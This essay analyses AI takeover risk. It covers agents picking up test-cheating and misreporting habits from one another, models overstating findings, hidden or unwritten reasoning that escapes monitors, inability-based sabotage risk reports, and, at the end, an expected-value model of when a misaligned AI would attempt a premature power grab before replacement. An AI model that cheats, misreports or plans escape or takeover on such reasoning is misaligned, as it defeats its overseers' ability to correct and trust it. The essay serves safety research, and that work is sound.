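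Most of the agents ran on the same OpenAI model, and all the tasks had the same kind of flaw. Results also differed greatly between models. Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it could see a cheat that had been accepted. So not every capable model picks up the habit from its teammates.

### A long-term aim or a local habit?

An agent that cheats to serve a long-term goal should keep cheating when its surroundings change, but Vaid's agents mostly did not. Within the same conversation, 70% of agents that had seen an accepted cheat cheated again on a new problem, compared with 32% of the others. When a fresh agent took over with only the first one's notes, the gap narrowed, with rates of 39% and 32%. Vaid also built networks of 256 agents, in which cheating spread from one planted cheater to 30% of the agents within a few rounds. When these networks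 moved to a second problem, all 3,055 agents followed the rules.

The tendency that Højmark and colleagues measured is more durable because training built it into the model. It appeared in many different tasks and didn't depend on what teammates were doing. But it did depend on what the model thought the grader wanted, and the model became much less willing to lie when that belief changed. A model with a fixed aim of its own might also adapt to the grader for tactical reasons. The researchers point out that their method can't distinguish a model that wants approval for its own sake from one that seeks approval to protect some other objective, for example by avoiding changes to itself.

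Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* describes the classic reward-seeker as an AI that wants a high reward on its current task. Such an AI gains nothing from a reward that arrives after the task is over, so it has less reason than Bostrom's AI to wait for years. Greenblatt still sees two ways today's habits could lead to a takeover. If companies train AIs on longer projects and judge the results later, the AIs could learn to pursue apparent success over longer periods, and eventually to tamper with whatever people use to judge them. Companies' efforts to remove visible cheating from their products could also favor an AI that games its training but takes care to look good everywhere else.

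A model's aims might also change after a company releases it. Redwood Research's *Risk from fitness-seeking AIs* warns that selfish, unambitious motives could develop into coordinated, long-term ones as AIs read what other AIs have written. Vaid's experiments make part of this more plausible because they show a habit spreading through a shared record, though they show no sign of the habit turning into an ambition.

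### Habits that push errors one way

These studies point to a third possibility besides random failure and a stable hidden goal. Many agents may share habits that push their errors in the same direction, even though none of them is working toward a distant goal. They may pick up these habits from the same training or from one another.

Shared biases can matter a great deal even if each agent's errors look mostly random. Hägele and colleagues found that averaging several answers from a model reduces the variance in proportion to the number of answers but does not change the bias. Suppose that 99% of each agent's error is variance and 1% is a shared bias toward overstating how safe a product is. If the agents' random errors are independent, the bias accounts for about half of the remaining error in the average of 100 agents, and about 99% in the average of 10,000. A company that relied on thousands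 of safety reports from these agents would consistently overestimate safety, and collecting more reports would not correct this.

Like agents that cause accidents, agents with a shared habit have no plan that would lead them to work around a new safeguard. But the habit could weaken the checks meant to catch an AI that does have a plan, especially if the reviewers share the habit. Shared habits also make Sohl-Dickstein's reassurance about inconsistent copies less secure, because the copies could make the same kind of error without agreeing on a goal.

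### An experiment to tell them apart

Researchers could give agents a long, harmless project with many chances to misreport their progress, and have each agent attempt it many times. They would first count how many misreports overstate progress and how many understate it. If both kinds were equally likely, 15 or more out of 20 misreports would overstate progress only about 2% of the time. An imbalance larger than chance would explain would count against purely random failure, but it would fit both of the other explanations.

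Researchers would next change what the agents believe the grader rewards, as Højmark and colleagues did, and run the project both with and without a record of other agents' work. Finally, they would let the agents accept a lower score on the current task in return for something useful later, such as lasting access to a computer or a say in how developers train the next model.

| Change to the experiment | Random failure | Shared habit | Stable hidden goal |
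|---|---|---|---|
| Repeat the project many times | Errors scatter | Errors lean one way | Errors lean one way, or do not appear until there is something to gain |
| Reverse what agents believe the grader rewards | No consistent change | A habit of pleasing the grader reverses too | Reports may change, but the agents keep working toward the same end |
| Remove other agents' work | Little change | The lean weakens if agents learned it from one another, and stays if training caused it | The aim stays |
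| Offer later influence for a lower score now | No consistent choice | Agents mostly take the score | Agents mostly take the influence |

The last row matters most for takeover, because habit alone doesn't explain why an agent would repeatedly give up reward now for power later. The researchers would need to offer different kinds of influence in different settings, since an agent might choose any one kind by mistake or because it thought the task required it.

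They would also have to check that the method works. They could train some models to have a hidden long-term goal and others to have only a habit of pleasing the grader, then see whether people who did not know which was which could sort them correctly. Højmark and colleagues validated their own method similarly, using models they had trained to please a particular authority. Even then, a capable AI with a hidden goal might recognize the offer of influence as a test and turn it down, so a refusal would be weaker evidence than an acceptance.

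## Whether the weak spots are disappearing

When all copies of an AI share a weakness, they can't correct it by voting, so it lasts until a better model replaces them. Better models arrived quickly in 2026. Some weaknesses that had looked fundamental in the spring were largely gone by November, but AI systems still did badly at other work, including parts of AI research.

### An index of jaggedness

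To find out whether AI is becoming less uneven, researchers need a way to measure unevenness. Morris and colleagues propose an index. They start by converting a model's score on each task into a z-score, the number of standard deviations by which the model is above or below the human average:

z = (model's score − human average) / human standard deviation

They then clip extreme values, so that anything above a limit C counts as C and anything below −C counts as −C. Their example uses C = 3. The jaggedness index, J, is the standard deviation of the clipped scores z′ across all N tasks:

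J = √( Σ(z′ − mean of z′)² / N )

A smooth model, by their definition, has an index of 0, and the index can't be higher than C.

Morris and colleagues work through an example with two tests, AIME 2025 (a 15-question mathematics competition for strong high-school students) and ARC-AGI-1 (a set of visual puzzles).

| | Human average | Human standard deviation | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Gemini 3 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
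| Mathematics | 6.24 | 3.5 | 13.20 (z = 1.99) | 14.25 (z = 2.29) |
| Visual puzzles | 64.2% | 22.8% | 41% (z = −1.02) | 75% (z = 0.47) |
| Jaggedness index | | | 1.50 | 0.91 |

With only two tasks, the index is half the distance between the z-scores. It fell because Google's newer model improved by about 1.5 standard deviations at the puzzles, the weaker ability, and only 0.3 at mathematics.

We can learn little about a model's overall abilities from two tests, and Morris and colleagues offer the numbers only to illustrate the method. They also treat the mathematics contestants as experts, so the comparison groups for the two tests differ. Because both tests have a maximum score, a model with perfect marks would get z-scores of 2.50 and 1.57 and an index of 0.47, however uneven its real abilities were.

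Clipping hides the highest peaks in a similar way. It keeps one extreme score from outweighing the others, but a model three standard deviations better than people at hacking gets the same clipped score as one 30 standard deviations better. If a model were at least three standard deviations ahead of people at everything, its index would be 0, even if its lead in hacking were ten times its lead in anything else.

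A rise in the index could also mean either more or less takeover risk. A model with z-scores of −1 and 1 has an index of 1. The index rises to 2 if the stronger ability improves to 3 or if the weaker one drops to −3. The first change could make the model much more dangerous, while the second might make it safer. Assessors would learn more from the separate scores, especially the lowest ones among the abilities a takeover requires.

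The choice of tasks also affects how jagged a model looks. Morris and colleagues suggest using either ten to twenty broad cognitive abilities or practical skills. One US government database lists 232 such skills, and a European one lists about 14,000. A model could look smooth on the shortest list and very jagged on the longest.

### Puzzles that stopped being hard

ARC-AGI-2 is a harder successor to the puzzles in that example. The solver sees a few pairs of colored grids, works out the rule that turns one grid into the other, and applies it to a new grid. Chollet and colleagues reported in *ARC-AGI-2* (May 2025) that OpenAI's o3 scored 3%. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra has since scored 95.8%, according to ARC Prize, the organization behind the tests, quoted in Mowshowitz's *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (November 2026).

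The next test in the series, ARC-AGI-3, puts the player in small interactive environments without explaining the rules. The ARC Prize Foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (March 2026) reported at launch that people could solve every environment and that leading models scored under 1%. Eight months later, Astra scored 70.3% with the standard test setup and 100% with one adapted for OpenAI's models.

The difference of almost 30 points came from the setup, which fits Aschenbrenner's view that some of AI's weaknesses are handicaps that better supporting software can remove. The lower figure is probably the better guide to how Astra handles unfamiliar tasks. The higher one shows what it can do after somebody has prepared a suitable setup, and an AI that programs well might be able to do some of that preparation itself.

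Models' ability to solve problems without writing out their reasoning has also improved faster than researchers predicted. Models usually reason in writing before they answer, which gives people something to monitor. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon* estimates that, without this written "chain of thought", an earlier version of Astra has a 50% time horizon between eight minutes and an hour, and probably between 15 and 40 minutes. The estimate is rough because the model came close to the maximum score on the tasks. Using data up to April 2026, the same researchers' median prediction was that such horizons could exceed seven minutes by 2028, and they expected about 30 minutes by the end of the decade.

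This weakness was reassuring, because Greenblatt's argument for trusting well-behaved AIs depends partly on AIs being unable to do much reasoning without writing it down. A task that takes a person half an hour is still far smaller than a takeover plan, but an AI would only need to keep the incriminating parts of the plan out of its written reasoning.

### Longer tasks, mostly in software

In November, Kinniment and colleagues found that time horizons were doubling about every 3.6 months, compared with about every seven months in METR's original data. Leading models usually matched or beat the skilled people who tried the same coding and optimization tasks. The models were also improving at tasks that are hard to score.

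Earlier forecasts now look slow. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) extended the trend at the time and projected that AI would reach a horizon of one working month, or 167 hours, between mid-2028 and mid-2031. Starting from 27 hours in November 2026 and doubling every 3.6 months, the horizon would reach 167 hours around September 2027.

The pace of improvement is better established than the level. In ErnestScribbler's reanalysis of METR's earlier results, the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation, although the horizons changed a lot. ErnestScribbler could not test whether METR tended to recruit stronger people for its harder tasks. If it did, the human times for those tasks would be too short, and the doubling time could change.

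The choice of curve matters too, and some of the uncertainty it adds works against people. METR (2026) reported in March that reasonable alternatives to its usual curve would lower the 50% horizons of recent models by up to 35% but raise their 80% horizons by up to 100%. If both changes applied in full, a 50% horizon that had seemed five times as long as the same model's 80% horizon would be only 1.6 times as long. The model would be less capable than it looked on long tasks and considerably more reliable on shorter ones.

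These figures come mainly from software work. METR expects horizons across all economically valuable tasks to differ by several orders of magnitude. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) found similar exponential growth in other fields, but at different levels. Its main comparison left out tests where the time a task takes people has little to do with whether AI succeeds. A time horizon means little for such work, so the trend can't show whether AI is getting better at it.

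Suppose the horizon in some weak field is about 16 minutes, 100 times shorter than in software. The table shows what happens at three growth rates for the weak field if software horizons keep doubling every 3.6 months.

| Doubling time in the weak field | Time until it reaches 27 hours | Gap with software after two years |
|---|---|---|
| 1.8 months | 1 year | Almost none |
| 3.6 months | 2 years | Still 100 times |
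| 7.2 months | 4 years | About 1,000 times |

In the middle row, the gap measured as a ratio never closes, but the weak field reaches today's software level only two years late. People who expect the gaps to close and people who expect them to last could both say this outcome supports their view. For a takeover, the important question is when the weak ability becomes good enough, regardless of how far the strong ones have advanced by then.

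### Agents at work inside OpenAI

Companies' own records show how agents perform on real work rather than tests. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that in October the company's agents completed, without help, 46% of the research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, compared with 23% in March.

The average covers very different kinds of work. Agents succeeded 79% of the time at monitoring training runs for signs of trouble, but only 25% of the time at writing the code that serves models to users. OpenAI's staff evidently still find the agents worth using. Udinmwen (2026), in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, reports that some researchers use up to $23,000 worth of agent work a day, and that OpenAI still considers people central to AI development.

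Agents needed more help on longer jobs. More than half of the successful tasks lasting four to eight hours required a person to step in, according to an earlier set of OpenAI's figures that the newsletter The Rundown AI covered in September. Those figures excluded tasks with uncertain outcomes, which could make the success rates look too high.

Naam argues that AI's performance on ordinary work is falling further behind its performance on benchmarks. An extrapolation from benchmark scores gave the best model on September 1 an 80% horizon of 26.7 hours, 133 times Naam's central estimate for real tasks at OpenAI. Naam also says the horizon for real tasks at OpenAI grew much more slowly between June and October than such extrapolations predict.

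Naam's estimate of a 12-minute horizon at 80% success and OpenAI's 46% success rate on tasks of two to four hours can both be right if the 50% horizon is a little over two hours, about 11 times the 80% horizon. The ratio was only about five in METR's original tests, so success would have to fall more gradually with task length on OpenAI's real tasks. The 50% horizon would be about a twelfth of METR's 27 hours. At METR's doubling rate, performance on OpenAI's real tasks would be about 13 months behind the benchmark. That gap is much smaller than Naam's ratio suggests, but it would keep growing if Naam is right about the pace.

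The slow growth is hard to interpret because researchers choose which jobs to give an agent. As agents improve, researchers may trust them with messier jobs that take the same amount of time, which could keep the success rate level. Rerunning June's tasks with October's agents would show how large this effect is.

### Inventing methods and choosing experiments

AI research is especially important because an AI that is good at it might remove its other weaknesses. Epoch AI's *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (October 2026) tested whether models could invent a training method as good as a recent human one that they had never seen. The models could spend thousands of dollars on experiments. GPT-5.6 Sol's method achieved 15% of the human method's gain, and Claude Fable 5's achieved 2%. Both models overstated their findings in their write-ups.

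Two newer models did better but still didn't fully solve the task. They had already been exposed to the human method, so their results are better evidence of whether they could reproduce the idea than of whether they could have come up with it.

AI looks much stronger in another experiment from the same month, Jaffe and Sherburn's *TasteVal* (October 2026). Models designed experiments for eight open-ended AI research problems and drew conclusions from the results, while a fixed coding agent ran the experiments. The researchers also recruited 24 human experts, and Claude Opus 5.5 was 2.3 times as efficient with computing power as the best human attempt on each problem. Models' efficiency had doubled about every three months since December 2025. If that rate was steady, AI would have matched the best human attempts less than four months before Opus 5.5's result.

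In the *AI 2027* scenario, AI in March 2027 still lacks what the scenario calls research taste, much of which is choosing good experiments. *TasteVal* suggests that AI overcame at least part of this weakness earlier than the scenario supposed.

Both results can be right. Jaffe and Sherburn gave the models a problem to investigate and measured how efficiently they made progress. Epoch AI asked for a new idea that worked, and compared it with one that had already succeeded for people. The recruited experts did not have that advantage, because they had to work on the problems they were given. The two studies also tested different models. A model may explore a given question very efficiently but still miss the idea that would make the exploration worthwhile.

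Kinniment and colleagues included some tasks that depend on judgment. In one, models had to design new AI evaluations for METR. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarizes an MIT Technology Review article, reports that METR's staff considered none of the designs useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

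These weaknesses haven't stopped AI from speeding up AI research. Mowshowitz (2026) describes METR's November study of Anthropic's internal evidence in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (RSI stands for recursive self-improvement). METR concluded that the company's models were improving about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to three times. AI's own contribution probably explained most of the increase, and METR saw no bottleneck that would keep progress from accelerating further.

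Outsiders can't check much of this. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, and that much of it had several plausible interpretations. A faster overall pace also doesn't show which abilities are improving, because Anthropic's models could be improving twice as fast only at what they already do well.

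### Shops, robots and persuasion

Evidence from outside software is much more limited. Andon Market, where the AI manager hired staff but lost money, is a single shop, so it can't establish a trend.

Physical work has no equivalent of METR's time horizons that covers plumbing, mining and chip manufacturing on one scale. Social abilities are difficult to measure because a realistic test of manipulation would involve manipulating people who hadn't agreed to it, so researchers have to rely on volunteers, simulations or incidents. TakeOverBench's persuasion score was more than a year old in April, so a large improvement could have gone unrecorded.

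Toner expected hard-to-score work to lag, and the results broadly fit. A computer can score the ARC puzzles and most of METR's tasks, while METR's staff had to judge the proposed evaluations. But OpenAI's agents usually failed to write code that serves models, even though such code can be scored at least partly by whether it works. Models also became very good at choosing experiments within a year, although that takes judgment.

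### Would a takeover need what is left?

Some of the remaining weaknesses would hardly hinder an AI trying to seize power. It could be bad at designing evaluations and grading philosophical arguments and still break into a bank. But AI needs to be good at that sort of work to help people with safety research. The gaps may therefore be closing in an unlucky order, as Alexander and Toner both feared they might.

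OpenAI's 25% looks more relevant, because an escaped AI would have to run copies of itself on rented or stolen computers. But it could use existing software for that, and it could try again after a harmless failure.

Poor judgment in work that is hard to check would be a greater handicap. METR's results suggest that models were still weak at some tasks of roughly this kind in November, but judging an evaluation is very different from judging a military general or a business partner. *TasteVal* gives reason not to assume that every skill involving judgment will improve slowly.

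Physical work is probably the largest remaining gap and the least measured. Its importance depends on whether a takeover would require AIs to maintain their own power stations and chip factories, which can't be determined from better puzzle scores. If it would, today's progress at puzzles and programming brings a takeover closer mainly by speeding up robotics research. If AIs can rely on people for that work, they may already have closed most of the gaps that matter for some routes to power.

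### New weak spots for old

There are always known tasks that AI can't do, partly because researchers keep finding new ones. A benchmark that every model passes is of little use, so designers look for tasks that current models fail. Scores on ARC-AGI-3 were near zero when it launched, although AI hadn't become worse at anything. How long a new gap lasts is more informative than whether one exists. On ARC-AGI-2, scores rose from 3% with o3 to 95.8% with Astra in 18 months. On ARC-AGI-3, they rose from under 1% to 70.3% in eight months.

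But these percentages don't measure ability on an even scale. The last few puzzles in a set may be much harder than the first few, or just as easy but badly worded. A jump of 90 points shows that models can now do something they couldn't do before, but not how much more capable they have become.

Progress can also create or reveal weaknesses. Morris and colleagues suggest that rewarding models for answers a computer can check may make their abilities more uneven, by improving particular skills while others lag. In Apollo Research and OpenAI's experiments, the same kind of training made o3 side with its grader more often. In Rabanser and colleagues' reliability study, some of the newest agents were worse than their predecessors at telling whether they had succeeded.

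Other weaknesses appear only when agents attempt longer tasks. If an agent can work for only ten minutes, nobody can see whether it would lose track of a month-long project. As agents become able to work for weeks, people will discover new kinds of failure. An AI attempting a takeover would run into the same failures, perhaps with nobody to help it recover.

### Measurements that would settle the forecast

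Researchers could choose a broad set of tasks now and test every important new model on it for several years. They could draw the tasks at random from a list of work activities, to avoid picking only what AI currently fails at, and then add the abilities that published takeover scenarios require. They would need to keep the tasks secret and publish each score without clipping it. If the lowest scores rose faster than the highest, the gaps would be closing. If the weakest abilities stayed two years behind or fell further back, Toner's forecast would look more plausible.

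AI companies could make their internal figures more useful in a similar way. OpenAI could take a random sample of its researchers' tasks, including those they do themselves, and test each new model on the same sample. This would separate improvement in the agents from changes in what people ask them to do.

Repeating Epoch AI's experiment would require human-invented methods that are newer than the models' training data. One success could be luck, so researchers would want perhaps a dozen such methods from different parts of the field. Models that regularly matched them would have closed one of the most consequential gaps left.

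Researchers would need a different test for Cotra and Narayanan's disagreement. They could take two copies of a model and give only one extra training on mathematics, programming and games. Both would then run a shop, negotiate with suppliers and organize an event. If the copy with extra training did these jobs much better, skill would be carrying over from work that is easy to practice, and the remaining gaps could close at about the same time.

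Researchers could learn some of this within a year. If horizons in a weak field doubled every 7.2 months, they would be about three times as long after a year. They would be about ten times as long with a doubling time of 3.6 months, and about 100 times as long with 1.8 months. Researchers could tell these rates apart even if their estimates of how long the tasks take people were wrong by a factor of two, because the same error would affect both measurements and largely cancel out.

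## What safety assessments infer from the limits of AI

How long AI's weak spots last also matters for deciding whether a model is safe to use now. Since October 2025, Anthropic has published several assessments of whether its own models could help bring about a catastrophe by acting against people's wishes, and METR has reviewed them. These assessments have rated the risk "low" or "very low", in large part because of what the models couldn't do.

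### How an inability argument works

If a catastrophe requires something an AI can't do, people don't need to know whether the AI would want to cause one. A prisoner on an island who can't swim won't escape by swimming, however much they want to leave. For a single attempt:

chance of catastrophe = chance the AI tries × chance it succeeds if it tries

If an AI's takeover attempt would have a one-in-a-million chance of success, the chance of a catastrophic takeover can't be higher than that, even if the AI is certain to try. This is useful because abilities are usually easier to test than aims, which an AI like the one Bostrom describes would hide until it could win.

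An AI's inability to hide things can also help indirectly, because testers can then take its good behavior more or less at face value. Suppose testers think there is a 10% chance that a model has dangerous aims, and their tests would expose such a model 95% of the time if it couldn't hide its aims but only 10% of the time if it could. A model with harmless aims always passes. The table shows what the testers should conclude if the model passes.

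| Chance that the model could hide dangerous aims | Chance that it has them, given that it passed |
|---|---|
| 0% | 0.6% |
| 20% | 2.4% |
| 50% | 5% |
| 100% | 9% |

The test result is the same in every row. The numbers are invented, but Anthropic's assessments depend heavily on this kind of reasoning.

### The pilot report of October 2025

Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025) explain in *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* that the company wrote its first sabotage risk assessment as practice. For more capable models, its safety policy would require an "affirmative case", which identifies the main risks from models with misaligned goals and explains how the company has reduced them to acceptable levels. Karnofsky, one of the report's four authors, had argued in 2022 that AIs could defeat humanity by sheer numbers.

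Anthropic (2025) put the risk from Claude Opus 4 at "very low, but not completely negligible". It said the model was unreliable at highly complex tasks, especially those that required more than tens of minutes of independent work. It also said the model couldn't reliably hide its reasoning or cover its tracks on complex tasks, even when asked to, and was unlikely to have dangerous goals that persisted across conversations.

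The evidence of unreliability came from standard tests and everyday use. Opus 4 occasionally got two-digit sums wrong and, like Claudius, tried to collect payments through accounts it had made up. To test concealment, Anthropic ran three experiments in which the model tried to undermine its work or its overseers without getting caught. In one, the model had an ordinary job and a secret harmful one. When it could reason at length, it was completely unable to keep the secret job out of its written reasoning. The evidence about goals came from an audit of the model's behavior, continued monitoring and experience with earlier models.

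Anthropic then considered nine ways in which a model could set up a later catastrophe, such as sabotaging safety research or escaping from the company's computers. It listed the model's limited ability as a direct obstacle to only two of them, but said that limited ability was central to many of its arguments, usually because it made the company confident that simple tests and monitoring would work. A handful of clear sabotage attempts could lead the company to withdraw or restrict the model, so a model attempting sabotage would have to avoid almost every noticeable mistake.

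This reasoning is less reassuring about harm that takes only one simple action. Anthropic was least able to rule out the model leaking company secrets, though it considered this the furthest of the nine from a catastrophe.

The company also considered whether Opus 4 might be faking its weaknesses, and thought this very unlikely. It had worked hard to train the model to be reliable, and the model's mistakes limited how widely staff used it, and such limited use wouldn't help most schemes. Reliability had also improved gradually from one model to the next, so for the weaknesses to be fake, models would have had to go quickly from real incompetence to pretending.

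METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) agreed with Anthropic that the risk of sabotage was low. Its main objection was that Opus 4 could in theory be doing a lot of "instinctual" misaligned reasoning, too simple for Anthropic's tests to reveal. METR still thought this was unlikely, partly because of experience with earlier models and partly because Opus 4's capabilities were limited.

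### From one model to four companies

Anthropic's *Sabotage Risk Report* for Claude Opus 4.6, from early 2026, presented the indirect argument as a separate claim. Part of the company's case was the model's "inability to undermine the alignment assessment", and part of the evidence for that was the model's limited reliability on complex tasks.

METR agreed in March that the risk was very low but not negligible. It had seen non-public material from Anthropic, and it based its view of Opus 4.6's abilities partly on its own time-horizon measurements. Its main doubt was about the alignment assessment, because models may behave differently when they recognize a test. METR also knew of some minor misbehavior that the assessment had missed. It was more confident because the model had already been in public use for weeks without a major incident or a dramatic new demonstration of ability.

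That record was weaker evidence than it seemed. The January break-in at a real organization involved an early version of Opus 4.6. Anthropic missed it in its first review and didn't find it until August, so a serious incident went unnoticed while both Anthropic and METR were judging the model. METR's statement may still have been correct, because it referred to public use.

In May, METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* extended the question to Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. The companies gave METR access to their most capable internal models, the models' raw written reasoning, and information about how the companies used and monitored AI. METR asked whether the companies' agents had the means, motive and opportunity for a "rogue deployment", a set of agents running without people's knowledge or permission.

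METR concluded that the agents plausibly had all three for a small rogue deployment. They did not have the means to make one highly robust against security and monitoring. METR expected this to change substantially within months.

The argument here rests mainly on the agents' limited ability, because METR had already accepted that they might try and might succeed in getting started. The evidence also had gaps. Any company could have withdrawn without public notice, and each could redact its own non-public information. METR also left out some unflattering claims that it couldn't solidly defend and that weren't particularly relevant to its conclusions.

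### The August 2026 report

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) covers the company's models as of July 15, mainly Claude Mythos 5 and a somewhat more capable internal model, "Model 2". Anthropic breaks the risk from each kind of misalignment into the chance that it exists, the harm it would cause, and the share of that harm safeguards would not prevent. The blog post *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) says the company raised its rating for misalignment risk from "very low" to "low".

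The report's first claim is that the models are unlikely to have strong "covert capabilities", meaning the ability to deliberately undermine human oversight. Anthropic's April *Alignment Risk Update* (2026) had considered related abilities in Claude Mythos Preview, including keeping secrets and reasoning in ways people can't read. The August evidence came largely from tests in which the models did badly at such things. Anthropic then treats not having seen severe misalignment as evidence that there probably isn't any, an inference that works only if the models couldn't have hidden it.

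According to Mowshowitz in *Anthropic Risk Report*, Anthropic acknowledges that many of its other claims would fail if this one were false. The company lists among its limitations that covert abilities may be stronger than it believes and that relevant abilities could change suddenly as models grow. Mowshowitz thinks the claim is probably true for now, but the evidence doesn't convince him, because a model with strong covert abilities might also hide them in tests. He also asks whether Anthropic would notice serious misbehavior, since it missed real break-ins during its own hacking tests.

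METR's reviewers were more critical in October than a year earlier. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) gave a best guess that the risk was low, based mainly on the models' limited capabilities rather than on safeguards or alignment training. They called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment", and they weren't confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. Examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version led them to think that its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

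METR's review was fairly brief and relied only on the internal version of Anthropic's report. Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted the review, but Jurkovic and colleagues report that it made no redactions. METR and Anthropic agree on the rating, but METR would find it much harder to agree for a more capable model, even if Anthropic's safeguards and training stayed the same.

### What tests can miss

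A model that passes a test of some dangerous ability clearly has that ability, but a failure shows only that the model didn't succeed with the instructions and tools it was given. Anthropic wrote in the pilot report that it was not highly confident it had drawn out everything Opus 4 could do, and that better instructions might noticeably improve the results. The setup can change results a lot, as it did for GPT-6.2 Astra on ARC-AGI-3.

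Testers can also miss a capability by chance. A model that succeeds at a task 1% of the time has about a 74% chance of failing all 30 of 30 independent test runs. If a company then gave it 10,000 similar opportunities, it would succeed about 100 times.

Jaggedness makes it harder to guess untested abilities from tested ones. Mowshowitz reports that Model 2 was only 1.5 points ahead on a general index of ability, or about a month of progress, but scored 62.8% on a measure of how well it could substitute for Anthropic's researchers, compared with 50.3% for Mythos 5. Anthropic found this large gain because it had a test for the skill, which is the one most likely to help AI acquire others. Assessors who saw only the index would have missed the gain.

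The same problem affects lists of dangerous scenarios. The August report considers eight pathways to catastrophe, and Anthropic argues that they are sufficient. Mowshowitz objects that the company had already thought about how to deal with those eight. Its success in dealing with them is therefore weak evidence about a pathway nobody has thought of, which an AI with an unusual set of strengths might be the first to find.

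### An argument with an expiry date

Even a correct inability argument applies only to models that still have the weakness. When Anthropic published its pilot report, the assessment already excluded two newer models, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Haiku 4.5. The company had seen warning signs that these models recognized tests. About a year later, Kinniment and colleagues measured a 27-hour time horizon, so the old description of Opus 4 clearly no longer fits the leading models.

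Arguments that AI is safe because it lacks some ability become harder to support as models improve, as assessments of whether AI could automate research show. In February 2026 Anthropic argued that the catastrophic risk from Opus 4.6 or weaker models automating research was very low. METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* explains that the models had already reached the top of most of the relevant tests, so the finding about their abilities rested mainly on a survey of 16 employees. METR did not think the report adequately supported its conclusion.

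By August, models had reached the top of Anthropic's best remaining task-based tests as well. In November, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that catastrophic risk from the July models had been low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. The review came almost four months after the date the report covered, and by then Anthropic had newer models.

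An AI that improves at long, complex tasks will probably also improve at concealment, so the direct and indirect forms of the argument may weaken together. In the invented example, suppose that a model with dangerous aims always acts on them. If it can't hide its aims and has a one-in-1,000 chance of success, the overall risk after it passes the tests is about six in a million. If there is a 50% chance that it can hide them and its chance of success is one in ten, the overall risk after it passes the same tests is about five in 1,000, roughly 900 times as high.

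### What would have to replace inability

Once AI systems can carry out and conceal a complex sabotage plan, safety assessments can no longer rely on the systems' limits. People would instead need evidence about the systems' aims that a capable AI couldn't fake, or safeguards that work even when the AI is trying to defeat them. In 2025, Anthropic expected that models in the fairly near future might be able to subvert many of its tests and safeguards, and that it might have to redesign many of its methods.

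Models' written reasoning is one source of evidence about their aims. Bowman and colleagues report that work on the pilot led Anthropic to change its training to make this reasoning more faithful and easier to monitor. Training can also easily damage this evidence. If graders also judge the reasoning, a model may learn to leave out whatever they dislike. According to Mowshowitz, the August report disclosed that Anthropic's training had exposed models' reasoning to grading pressure "quite a lot".

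Researchers can also study a model's internal workings instead of relying on what it writes or does. They could check any of these methods with another blind test on models trained to have a hidden aim, but such models are hard to make. In its report on Opus 4.6, Anthropic counted the difficulty of producing subtly misaligned research models as part of its case for low risk. This difficulty also leaves researchers with few realistic examples for testing their detection methods.

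Safeguards need similar tests. Skilled people and capable AI systems could try to defeat them under controlled conditions, while outside evaluators record how often the attempts succeed. The results would have to hold for models somewhat stronger than current ones, or they too would soon be out of date.

Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, argues that there are no settled methods for measuring whether an AI might try to take control, and that it's hard to tell whether companies' training has just taught models to game alignment tests. She thinks most companies' claims are too imprecise to verify, so she wants companies and outside investigators to publish much more of the underlying evidence for other scientists to judge. This would be a big change from METR's November study of AI-accelerated research, which Anthropic heavily redacted to avoid helping competitors.

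In the meantime, Cotra thinks companies should slow down whenever that is necessary to manage their own safety. She expects the whole industry will probably need shared technical standards, enforced internationally, to keep the risk acceptably low permanently.

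## Whether a weak misaligned AI would act too early

An AI with almost no chance of taking over might still try. A premature attempt is a bid for power that a misaligned AI makes before it is able to succeed. The inability arguments in Anthropic's risk reports give reasons to think an attempt would fail, but not that an attempt is unlikely. The likelihood of a premature attempt depends on what the AI expects to happen if it waits and on how well it judges its own abilities.

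### Reasons to hurry and reasons to wait

The AI in Bostrom's scenario can wait because it expects to still exist, with the same aims, when it is strong enough to win. A present-day model can't count on either, because companies often replace their models within months and further training might change its aims.

*Wouldn't weak AI agents provide warning?*, a question on an online forum, describes an AI at about 70 to 120% of human ability that could best achieve its goal by destroying humanity. An attempt would probably fail. But its testers may discard it after testing, and it knows that developers are working on stronger AIs. Those AIs are unlikely to share its aims, especially if developers vary the design and random starting point of each model. If the AI values success highly enough, it may prefer to act now, despite the small chance of success, because it would have no chance later.

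Training adds to the pressure to act early. An AI that understands how training works may give graders whatever they reward, whatever its real aim is. Training would then neither penalize that aim nor protect it, so it could change as a side effect. Suppose the AI's chance of success if it survives with its aims intact doubles every six months, while its chance of surviving that way halves every three. After six months, it would be twice as likely to succeed if it survived but only a quarter as likely to have survived, so waiting would have halved its overall chance of success.

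On the other hand, a later attempt might start with more copies, better tools and access to more of the economy. And if an early attempt failed, people could shut the AI down, study what it did and train its successors to be less like it.

### The choice in numbers

Let a successful takeover be worth 1 to the AI and a failed one 0. Let p be the AI's chance of success if it acts now, and q its chance if it waits and gets to try later. Let r be the chance that people replace it before it can try, and b the value it places on having cooperated until it was replaced.

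value of acting now = p

value of waiting = (1 − r) × q + r × b

Suppose the AI would have a 60% chance of success later, but there is a 95% chance that people replace it first. Waiting then gives it a 3% chance of success (5% of 60%). If being replaced is worth nothing to it, the AI does better by acting now if its current chance of success is above 3%.

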